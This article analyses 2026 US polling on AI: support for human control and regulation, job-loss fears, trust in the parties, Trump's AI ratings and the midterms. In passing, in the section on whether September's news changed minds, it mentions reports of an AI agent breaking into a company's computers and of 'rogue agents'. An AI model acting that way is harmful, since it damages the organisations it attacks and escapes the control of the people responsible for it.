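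The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and it groups the answers in a way that makes the public look more hostile than it may be. Someone who would welcome expert-level AI once it was safe is counted with someone who wants to ban it forever. The survey also found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards", but a person can agree with that and still expect companies to have proper safeguards. Still, making control a condition of development is probably close to what many of AP-NORC's respondents had in mind, and people can support it without expecting disaster.

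### Who should set the rules?

AP-NORC asked about the US government's approach to AI, so people who rated human control highly were giving the government at least some role. Other surveys show that most people want the government to do more than it has.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from two survey waves, one of 1,330 people in February and March and one of 1,320 in June and July.

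| Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adult citizens | 65% | 68% |
| Democrats | 77% | 80% |
| Independents | 61% | 61% |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% |

In both waves, only 8% said that the government had done too much.

The overall change, 2.5 points before rounding, is too small to mean much. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. The increase among Republicans looks bigger, but each wave included only a little over 500 of them, so the margin of error on the change is about 8 points.

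Annenberg could have detected a large shift if there had been one. It interviewed mostly the same people both times, which makes real changes easier to see, and it detected the rise in opposition to local data centers.

Some people who are optimistic about AI also support regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that in the first wave, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country said the government had done too little, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative impact.

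Other pollsters found similar majorities with differently worded questions. In the Rutgers survey, 59% said that AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Strict regulation had the support of 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll from May in which 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent.

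Few people want to leave the rules to the companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. But a person could support independent standards whether Congress, a panel of scientists or an outside testing company wrote them.

Americans are less sure who should be in charge. In February and March, 52% told Annenberg that the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI and 15% chose state governments, but a third weren't sure. Balara noted in December 2025 that voters who favored careful development of AI didn't agree on who should regulate it. Most Americans also doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. Some people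 apparently want the government to control AI but don't believe it will.

Some people who want human control don't think the government has neglected it. If about 80% of Republicans rate control highly and 58% say the government has done too little to regulate AI, at least a fifth want control but don't think the government has fallen short. Some of them may believe existing rules are enough. Others may think keeping control of AI is mainly a job for the engineers who build it or the people who use it.

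### Did the news in September change people's minds?

To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after the slowdown calls. Annenberg's second wave ended on 19 July, before both those calls and Anthropic's disclosures, so it can't provide that comparison.

Quinnipiac did repeat a question, and the answers barely changed between March and September. In March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% said so. With about 1,200 respondents, each poll's margin of error would be at least 2.8 points, so the 2-point fall isn't evidence of a real change.

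But that question may have been a poor test. Someone who reads about an AI agent breaking into a company's computers might worry more about humanity's future and still expect AI to help with their emails. A question about loss of control would be more likely to show a change.

YouGov's results give more reason to think that opinion moved. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in its poll of 18–21 September, just after the slowdown calls. But worry was already growing. Later in 2025, YouGov found more people concerned about AI ending the human race than in March of that year. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) described a long-term rise in Americans' worry about AI, based on Pew surveys that ended in June. The September news may have sped up an increase that had already begun.

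The long-term increase has occurred among liberals but not conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the latest figures at 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. If company leaders' warnings and news about rogue agents had driven the change, conservatives should have become at least a little more worried too, unless they ignored the news or trusted Trump's view of it.

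Rutgers found a similar split when it asked whether people were confident that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were, while the overall figure hardly changed. Trump returned to the White House between the two surveys, so people may have been judging who was in charge of AI as much as the technology itself.

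## What does it mean to want workers protected?

Eight in 10 adults rated protecting US workers highly, but AP-NORC didn't ask them what the government should protect workers from, or how. The obvious threat is losing a job to software. But people might also want protection from a program that sets their shifts, or from never getting hired. Politicians have long promised to protect US workers from imports and immigration, and some respondents may have had those in mind, even though the question was about AI.

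### What do people expect AI to do to jobs?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs. Majorities in four 2026 polls shared this kind of worry, though the questions differed. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults by telephone about "the number of job opportunities for people". In April, Fox News asked registered voters whether AI helps or hurts US job creation (Balara, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 2026). In May, CBS News (2026) asked an online YouGov sample about the number of jobs available. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked about jobs over the next 20 years.

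| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Fewer jobs, or AI hurts | More jobs, or AI helps | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | 70% | 7% | 18% |
| Balara, on Fox News's poll | 17–20 April | 1,001 registered voters | 56% | 21% | 21% |
| CBS News | 13–15 May | 2,064 adults | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | 71% | 5% | 10% |

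Fox News got the lowest figure, perhaps because it asked about what AI is doing now. It is easier to believe that AI will cut jobs over 20 years than that it already has. The highest figure comes from Gallup's survey with Bentley University, *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), in which 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years.

This pessimism has grown quickly. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup's figure rose 6 points in a year.

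Polls differ on how pessimistic young people are about jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, the youngest adults, born between 1997 and 2008, were the most pessimistic, with 81% expecting fewer opportunities. In the CBS News poll, people under 30, almost exactly the same group, were the least pessimistic, at 57%. The two organizations' explanations also conflict. CBS News suggested that young people worry less because they know AI better, while a Quinnipiac professor said that the people most familiar with AI were the least optimistic about jobs.

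A gap of 24 points is too large to be chance, even with small samples of young people. The CBS News result looks like the odder of the two, because 21% of people under 30 in that poll said AI would *increase* the number of jobs, compared with 4% in the Quinnipiac poll and 5% of those aged 18 to 29 in Gallup's. Some of the CBS News respondents may have clicked through the questions without reading them.

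But other polls don't show that young people are the most pessimistic either. McClain and Park found that 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, about the same as people aged 30 to 64. Young adults do stand out for how fast they have changed their minds. The Pew figure for them was 12 points higher than in 2024, and Gallup's rose 13 points in a single year.

Many people apparently expect AI to make the country richer without creating more jobs. In October, the research company CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults online for Axios. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that people who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 points. But people who disagreed that it would create more jobs outnumbered those who agreed by about 30 points.

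Many also think companies intend this. In the CBS News poll, 78% said AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, including 71% of Republicans. In answer to another question, 68% said the companies were trying to make tasks easier for people. At least 46% must have said yes to both, so many of the 78% don't see replacing workers as the industry's only aim.

### Do people fear for their own jobs?

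Most workers are less worried about their own jobs than Ron Theusch, the truck driver Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, is about his. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 30% of employed adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, and 48% said they were not concerned at all.

About 7 in 10 people expect fewer jobs, but only 3 in 10 workers fear for their own. Both groups could be right, though some of the workers' confidence may be wishful thinking. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but nine in ten workers would keep theirs.

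More people now fear for their own jobs, too. Quinnipiac's figure was 21% in April 2025. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported a similar rise in Gallup's polling, from 20% to 27% in a year, on a question about technology in general.

Theusch is also unusual for a blue-collar worker. In the Quinnipiac poll, 60% of blue-collar workers were not at all concerned about their own job, compared with 41% of white-collar workers. White-collar workers were also more likely to use AI at work (49% to 18%), so they have seen more of what it can do in their own field.

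This fits the findings of Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, which draws on four waves of Gallup surveys between 2023 and early 2026. People who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. Using AI may cause some of this anxiety, but people also probably use AI most in the jobs it threatens most. Among workers with well-organized managers, anxiety did not rise with use.

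Quinnipiac asked only employed people about losing their jobs, so a graduate who had spent six months looking for work would not have been included. This may be why just 26% of employed people in the youngest group feared for their own job, even though 81% of that group expected fewer opportunities. For many of them, the threat may be that they can't find a job in the first place.

### Has AI cost people jobs so far?

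The best evidence suggests that AI has not reduced the total number of US jobs but may have made some jobs harder for young people to get.

Much of this evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million ADP records each month up to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect, divided them into five groups, and compared each group's employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

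Overall employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, every 100 jobs held by people that age would have become 110. They became 89, which is 19% fewer. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

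This gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mainly use it to help with their work, employment was flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid saying that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The exposed occupations had also begun to follow a different path before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.

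Interest rates are another possible cause. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from a Stanford University institute, cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after rates began to rise but before ChatGPT came out. But the gap for young workers kept widening long after rates had peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later. AI probably explains more of the recent decline than of the earlier decline.

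Studies of unemployment are less consistent. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find new jobs. But SIEPR found that unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.85 among the least exposed. Economists measure exposure in several ways, which could explain some of the disagreement.

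In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They still found no significant increase when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed.

This doesn't rule out the payroll result. A graduate who can't get a job as a programmer and works in a restaurant instead reduces the number of young programmers without adding to unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also relied on a government household survey, which includes far fewer young people than ADP's records do, so it could miss a modest effect.

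SIEPR reports no evidence that companies advertise fewer jobs after adopting AI, and says that advertisements for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the past year. Only 5% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported job gains as losses.

Layoff announcements look more alarming. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 28% of November's cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). From January to November, they blamed it for 142,393 cuts, which was 21% of the total and 160% more than a year earlier, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data.

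Yet *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 announced job cuts of all kinds over those eleven months, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Employers are announcing fewer layoffs but blaming AI for more of them. Some of these claims are probably true. In other cases, as SIEPR notes, companies seem to be freeing up cash to invest in AI or reversing pandemic over-hiring. Companies can also announce cuts years before making them. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

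The public may still be right to expect fewer jobs, because most of the polls asked about the future and the studies cover only the period up to mid-2026. Even the voters who told Fox News that AI hurts "job creation" have a point if they meant hiring.

### Which protections do people support?

Some people would rather restrict AI than help workers adjust to it. In a separate poll in March, CBS News (2026) found that more people wanted government policy to restrict AI use than to promote it, and those who expected job losses were more likely to favor restrictions.

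Polls on specific measures are harder to interpret than polls on fears. The widest-ranging, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), covers 79 economic policies. CSAIP develops policies for spreading the gains from AI, and it worked with Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy, then had to support or oppose it. The opposing arguments make this a tougher test than most. But CSAIP would like many of these policies to succeed, and with no undecided option, people without a real opinion had to pick a side.

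**Notice of AI-related layoffs.** Federal law already makes most employers with at least 100 workers give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. A new rule could make them say whether AI was a reason, so economists would no longer have to rely on the reasons companies choose to announce. It could also require more notice when AI was a reason, which would give workers longer to look for another job. Neither change would help people who never get hired.

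In Quinnipiac's March poll, which didn't ask about layoffs, 76% of adults, including 67% of Republicans, thought businesses weren't open enough about their use of AI. People who think so would probably like a notice rule, but they weren't considering its cost to employers or whether it should be law.

**Retraining.** The government or an employer would pay for courses or apprenticeships that prepare people for different work. In August, CSAIP reported strong support for retraining workers affected by automation. Policies on training and the labor market drew significantly more support than those on taxes, income support or ownership of AI companies.

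Retraining is familiar and hard to object to, but it works only if people can tell which jobs will last. Even then, an experienced accountant may not want to start again as an electrician. Apprenticeships might fit the evidence better than courses for laid-off workers, because they give young people a first job, which seems to be getting harder to find.

A law could limit automated hiring and firing by requiring a person to make the final decision, letting people appeal to a human, or banning software from the process altogether. In the Rutgers survey from July and August, the most recent evidence on hiring, fewer than 1 in 10 adults would let AI alone decide who gets a job.

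Firing is different because the person affected already has a job to lose. When Quinnipiac asked a related question in March, 80% of adults said they would be unwilling to have a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning tasks and setting schedules, and 15% said they would be willing. An AI supervisor that could also fire people would presumably be even less popular. With so few people willing, a limit on automated management would face little resistance from workers, though refusing such a job isn't quite the same as wanting to ban it.

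Opinion on the use of AI in hiring may be slower to change than opinion on its other uses. Gallup found that fewer people thought AI was worse than humans at driving or at giving financial and medical advice than in 2023. Views of its hiring recommendations had hardly changed.

**Taxes on automation.** A company that employs a clerk pays payroll tax on the clerk's wages, but it pays none if software does the work. A tax on automation would reduce that advantage, either by charging companies that replace workers or by taxing the companies that sell AI. The first version is hard to enforce because a company that grows without hiring hasn't replaced anyone in particular.

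CSAIP found less support for taxes as a group than for training, and notes that these taxes were among the least familiar ideas in its survey. It also found significant support for policies that make AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause. People may like a tax on OpenAI much more than a tax on the local factory that buys a robot, even if both raise the same amount for the same purpose.

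The simplest form of **income support** is larger or longer-lasting unemployment benefits. Another is wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. If a worker went from $30 an hour to $20 and the insurance covered half the gap, they would receive an extra $5 an hour. More ambitious plans would send regular payments to everyone, perhaps from a public fund that owned shares in AI companies.

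CSAIP found strong support for strengthening the existing safety net, but less for income support as a group than for training. That may partly reflect a preference for help that leads back to work. Unemployment benefits generally go to people who have recently held a job, so making them more generous would do little for a new graduate.

### Does support last once a policy has a cost or a sponsor?

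Support for the general goal is easy to find. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters called it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. That is close to AP-NORC's figure, and neither question named a policy that respondents might dislike.

Specific policies do less well after an opposing argument. CSAIP gives its results as net support, meaning the share in favor minus the share against. Since everyone had to choose, a net score of +40 means 70% in favor and 30% against. Converting its totals in this way gives the following:

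| Support after hearing both sides | Number of policies |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | About 12 |
| From 57.5% to just under 70% | About 36 |
| More than 50% but under 57.5% | 13 |
| 50% or less | 18 |

Only about one policy in seven kept the support of 70% of respondents after the arguments, and supporting a policy didn't require anyone to pay for it. The totals also don't show how far support for each policy fell, because some policies may have been unpopular before the arguments.

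Policies that mentioned AI were less likely to have majority support (31 of 48) than general policies that didn't (30 of 31). CSAIP included the general policies as a baseline, and many of them are probably old and well-known ideas, so the word "AI" may not explain the difference. Still, people who are worried about AI don't seem to support a policy more readily just because it is about AI.

CSAIP says the arguments were about the policies, not the politicians behind them. Party labels would probably matter, because Democrats and Republicans start from different expectations. In the Quinnipiac poll, 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. If about 80% of Republicans consider protecting workers a high priority, then at least about a fifth of Republicans hold that view without expecting AI to cut jobs overall. They might accept retraining as a precaution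 but see less need for a new tax.

The parties are even further apart on whether to trust the government with the job. CBS News found that 80% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans doubted that US government policy would make sure AI is used in appropriate ways. With a Republican in the White House, a Democrat could want workers protected and still distrust the administration's plan. Many Republicans would probably feel the same way about a Democratic president's plan.

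## Whom do Americans trust to handle AI?

Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. When AP-NORC asked which party adults trusted to do a better job of handling it, 23% said the Democrats and 21% said the Republicans. Another 39% trusted neither, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally.

The margin of error on the difference between these two answers is nearly 4 points, so the 2-point gap means very little and the Republicans could be slightly ahead.

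About 6 in 10 adults picked one party or trusted both equally, so when Ortutay and Sanders write that Americans have "little trust in either party", that shouldn't be taken to mean that almost nobody trusts either one. But someone who expects the Democrats to handle AI badly and the Republicans to handle it worse could honestly choose the Democrats, so the share of people with little faith in either party is probably higher than 39%. The poll can't show how much higher.

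Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle AI better, and roughly 3 in 10 in each party trusted neither. Nationally, 39% trusted neither, so the share must have been much higher among the remaining adults, mostly independents who don't lean toward a party. If that group makes up about a fifth of adults, as it did of the interviews, about three-quarters of it trusted neither party. These inputs are rounded, so the true figure could be closer to 60%.

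### How do the answer options change the result?

Other pollsters asked about the parties and AI in 2026, and their results vary widely with the answers they offered. NBC News let registered voters say "neither" or "about the same", and Particle.news' *NBC Poll* summarizes the results. Fox News reported figures only for the two parties, which together accounted for all but 3% of voters. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, compared the Democrats with "Trump and Republicans" in *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), and grouped people who trusted neither with people who were unsure.

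| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers | Democrats' share of those who picked a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle.news, on NBC News's poll | 27 February–3 March | 19% | 20% | 33% neither, 24% about the same | 49% |
| Balara, on Fox News's poll | 17–20 April | 51% | 46% | About 3% | 53% |
| Labow, on AP-NORC's poll | 24–28 September | 23% | 21% | 39% neither, nearly 2 in 10 both equally | 52% |
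| Navigator Research | 1–5 October | 32% | 23% | 44% neither or unsure | 58% |

Each party had more than twice as much support on AI in the Fox News poll as in the AP-NORC poll. Most of the difference probably comes from people who had no real preference but had to choose a party in the Fox News poll. Fox News measured which way voters lean when pushed, which is closer to what happens in a voting booth, while AP-NORC measured how many lean toward a party without being pushed.

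The balance between the parties changes much less than the totals. In the first three polls, the Democrats got about half of the people who picked a party, so offering "neither" seems to take support from both parties about equally. In the Fox News poll, independents preferred the Democrats by 54% to 46%, and so did 13% of Republicans, but Balara describes the overall difference between the parties as within the margin of error.

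The 9-point Democratic lead in Navigator Research's poll stands out. Naming Trump in the question doesn't seem to have hurt the Republicans much, because their 23% is close to their share in the AP-NORC poll. The Democrats did better than in the AP-NORC poll, perhaps because Navigator Research had no option for trusting both parties equally, and some people who would have chosen it picked the Democrats instead. Navigator Research's poll also came out a few weeks before an election that went badly for the Republicans, so a small real shift in opinion is possible.

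NBC News's 33% for "neither" in March and AP-NORC's 39% in September are weak evidence that distrust grew, because the two polls worded the remaining option differently. Someone who thinks both parties are equally bad on AI could tell NBC News that they are "about the same", but would be unlikely to tell AP-NORC that they trust both equally. Together, "neither" and the remaining option drew 57% in March and about 56% in September. The polls also differ in that NBC News interviewed only registered voters, in a sample of 1,000.

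News reports overstated that poll's findings, and people could overstate AP-NORC's in the same way. Only a third of voters had said "neither", but the Washington Times (2026) wrote in March that voters "don't trust either political party" to handle AI's problems adequately, and NBC News' *Poll* opened in similar terms.

### Is Trump's rating on AI really about AI?

Trump did poorly on AI in the AP-NORC poll, with 31% of adults approving and 67% disapproving. The same people also rated Trump's presidency as a whole and the handling of other issues, as AP-NORC reports:

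| Trump's handling of | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| The presidency overall | 31% | 69% |
| AI | 31% | 67% |
| The economy | 26% | 73% |
| Immigration | 39% | 60% |

Trump's rating on AI is almost identical to his overall rating. The most likely reason is that many people hadn't formed an opinion of his AI policy and answered from their general opinion of him.

Some adults judge Trump differently on particular issues than they do overall. At least 8% of adults must approve of him on immigration without approving overall, and at least 5% must approve overall but not on the economy. Voters have heard him talk about both issues for a decade. The totals show no sign that people judge him separately on AI.

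But matching totals don't prove that people answered both questions the same way. Some of Trump's supporters may dislike the refusal to slow AI down, while an equal number of his critics may like it. Checking this would require a breakdown of the AI answers by overall approval.

Another September poll nearly tests this, because it let people say they weren't sure. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, but doesn't name the pollster. Only 2% were unsure about Trump's performance as president, while 29% were unsure about the handling of AI policy. Approval was 37% overall and 19% on AI.

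Most of the fall came from Republicans. Among them, 77% approved of Trump overall, but only 40% approved of him on AI and 42% weren't sure. Only 10% of Democrats were unsure about AI, while 86% disapproved, slightly fewer than the 95% who disapproved of him overall. In the AP-NORC poll, only about 2% of adults said neither "approve" nor "disapprove". If AP-NORC had encouraged people to say "not sure", many Republicans would probably have moved out of "approve", lowering its 31% approval on AI.

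More people also had no opinion in two later polls. Navigator Research conducted one in early October, and EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the other, a Reuters/Ipsos poll from November.

| Trump's handling of AI | Respondents | Approve | Disapprove | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, mid-September | Likely voters | 19% | 52% | 29% |
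| AP-NORC, late September | Adults | 31% | 67% | 2% |
| Navigator Research, early October | Americans | 33% | 52% | 15% |
| EconoTimes, on Reuters/Ipsos's November poll | Registered voters | 26% | 56% | 18% |

More than half of respondents disapproved in every poll, including those that made it easy not to answer. But AP-NORC's figure of 67% probably includes people who know little about what the administration has done.

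On 18–21 September, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,401 registered voters about their confidence in Trump's handling of AI, rather than their approval of it. People can base their confidence on what they expect a president to do, whereas approval is a judgment of what he has already done. A Republican who hasn't followed AI policy might hesitate to approve of it but still feel confident that Trump would make the right decision in a crisis. The two measures therefore need not match, even in polls taken a week apart.

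The Democrats have gained surprisingly little from Trump's unpopularity. While 67% of adults disapproved of Trump on AI, only 23% trusted the Democrats more. So at least 44% of adults, about two-thirds of those who disapproved, disapproved of Trump but did not choose the Democrats.

### Why doesn't either party own the issue?

Political scientists say that a party "owns" an issue when voters generally consider it more competent on that issue, regardless of its current proposals. In the US, Democrats have usually had this advantage on health care and Republicans on crime. A party gains in campaigns by getting voters to think about the issues it owns. A Democrat who talks about health care reminds voters of a reason to vote Democratic, but a candidate who talks about AI can't count on the same effect.

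One possible reason that neither party is clearly more trusted on AI is that each is divided. CBS News found Republicans split on the government's AI policy, even with a Republican president. In January, Fox News found that 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Republican men (55%) and very conservative voters (52%) were among the few other groups in which a majority was confident.

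Some Republicans also think Trump's priorities differ from their own. In *Trump and AI*, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but 42% thought Trump put innovation first and 28% thought he put safety first. So at least 15% of Republicans put safety first but thought Trump put innovation first.

But division among supporters can't be the main reason, because Democrats are much more united than Republicans and trust their own party no more than Republicans trust theirs. Large majorities of Democrats think that AI is developing too fast and that the government has done too little to regulate it, but only about half trust their party to do better on AI than the Republicans.

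General distrust of politics explains more. Fortune (2026) reports that the Democratic Party was less popular than AI in the NBC News poll, with a net rating of −22 compared with −20. AP-NORC (2026) surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August in a study with the nonprofit USAFacts. Only 12% said Democratic campaign messages were regularly based on facts, and 12% said the same of Republican messages. 10% thought policymakers usually based their decisions on facts.

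Stewart, the Utah teacher, told AP that nobody in Washington was doing much for anyone but themselves, and that she didn't expect the Democrats to do better on AI. Her complaint was about politicians in general, and she might have said the same about housing or health care.

Distrust of *government* fits the results less well. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. In the study with USAFacts, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI well, according to Pew.

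In the AP-NORC poll, roughly 3 in 10 Democrats and a similar share of Republicans answered "neither". This suggests that distrust of government doesn't explain the answer, because if it did, Democrats should now give it more often than Republicans.

Confidence in the government's handling of AI has also been low for years. In the January Fox News poll, 63% of voters had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly. Fox News notes that this has hardly changed since 2023, although a new president took office in between. Most likely, Republicans became more confident and Democrats less so, which left the total about the same. Rutgers found this pattern when it asked whether AI would serve the public interest.

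Pew's overall result was less negative, with 44% trusting the US to regulate AI well and 47% not. Pew asked about "the US" rather than the federal government, which may have led fewer people to think of politicians.

Navigator Research asked the same question about other issues, which gives a rough way to separate general distrust of the parties from the effect of AI itself. The share who trusted neither party or weren't sure was 20% on immigration, 26% on jobs and the economy, and 44% on AI. People who dislike both parties whatever the subject probably account for roughly 20 to 26 points of the AI figure, so the other 18 to 24 must come from something about AI.

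The most likely explanation is that AI is new as a political issue, though not as a subject of conversation. In a Navigator Research poll taken weeks after AI leaders called for a slowdown, 83% of Americans said they were hearing news about AI, but 65% were unfamiliar with OpenAI's Sam Altman and 83% with Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

Opinions of AI also change quickly, as is typical of issues people haven't connected to their party. In Navigator Research's September poll, Republicans were almost evenly split on AI, with 47% favorable and 48% unfavorable. A month later they were favorable by 54% to 39%. Opinion on an established party issue like abortion would rarely change that much in a month.

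Supporters of the two parties also often want similar things. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents saw at least some risk to society from AI, though Democrats are far more likely to call the risks "very serious". But a voter who hears both parties promise to protect workers and keep AI under control has little basis for preferring one.

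If the parties are almost level on AI only because the issue is new, one of them should have begun to pull ahead as AI became more prominent. But NBC News found them almost level in March, and AP-NORC found the same in October, after a summer and early fall full of news about AI. Seven months may be too short for a lead to develop, especially when most voters are focused on other things.

### Did AI matter in the midterms?

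After the November election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their votes, and AI came last at 1%. Cygnal's founder reported the result in a webinar covered by Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

Earlier polls had similar results. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country, compared with 29% who chose the cost of living. Another 3% ranked AI second. Just before the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that the economy and living costs had ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey.

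AP ran a much larger survey of about 80,000 people who voted, across all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). About 4 in 10 called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), which leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

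These questions can understate AI's influence because people have to sort their worries into categories. Someone who blames a new data center for a higher electricity bill will probably say they voted on the cost of living. Someone who thinks software is taking their children's jobs might choose the economy. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic campaigns, said at the same webinar that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than being angry about one specific thing AI was doing.

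Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centers. The places that held these votes weren't typical of the country, since communities usually put a project on the ballot after it has caused a dispute. But that alone probably doesn't explain such a lopsided result, which is also consistent with the national polls on local data centers.

The local votes are weak evidence of which party people trust on AI. A voter can reject a data center without deciding which party would handle AI better, and supporters of both parties oppose having data centers nearby.

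The governors' races don't clearly show whom voters trust on AI. In Texas, Ohio and Georgia, Democrats who took a hard line on data centers ended long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Republicans had a bad election generally. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump, which could have decided these races whatever the candidates said about data centers.

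Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election. Respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, two industries that Democrats have campaigned against for years. Because the question presupposed a crackdown, the answers don't measure how many people wanted one. They do suggest that many voters see AI companies as a natural target for Democrats, even though few trust the party to handle AI.

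Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, 21% of adults had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or issue on the ballot, but only 10% had used it or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for.

Data centers may be the Democrats' best chance to gain an advantage on AI. They are visible, they affect household bills, and the party's new governors can act on them without waiting for Congress. Republicans could still compete, because most of their voters also want limits on new data centers. If Republican governors adopt similar rules, voters may again see little difference between the parties.

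## Would the priorities hold if people had to choose between them?

The AP-NORC poll didn't ask people to rank its six goals, so someone could call all of them extremely important without choosing between them. Either party can likewise promise to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation, as long as it doesn't have to say which should come first.

When other pollsters have made people choose between safety and innovation, most Americans have chosen safety, by a wide margin. The margin is smaller in some polls that mention losing to China. Very few people name AI as the country's biggest problem.

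### What do rating questions measure well?

AP-NORC had people rate each item separately. A forced-choice question, which makes people pick one item over another, can give very different results for the same issue. Hartig (2026) reported in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* that clear majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters called the future of democracy very important to their vote. But when AP had voters name a single most important issue, only about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. Many voters evidently consider democracy very important but rank another issue higher.

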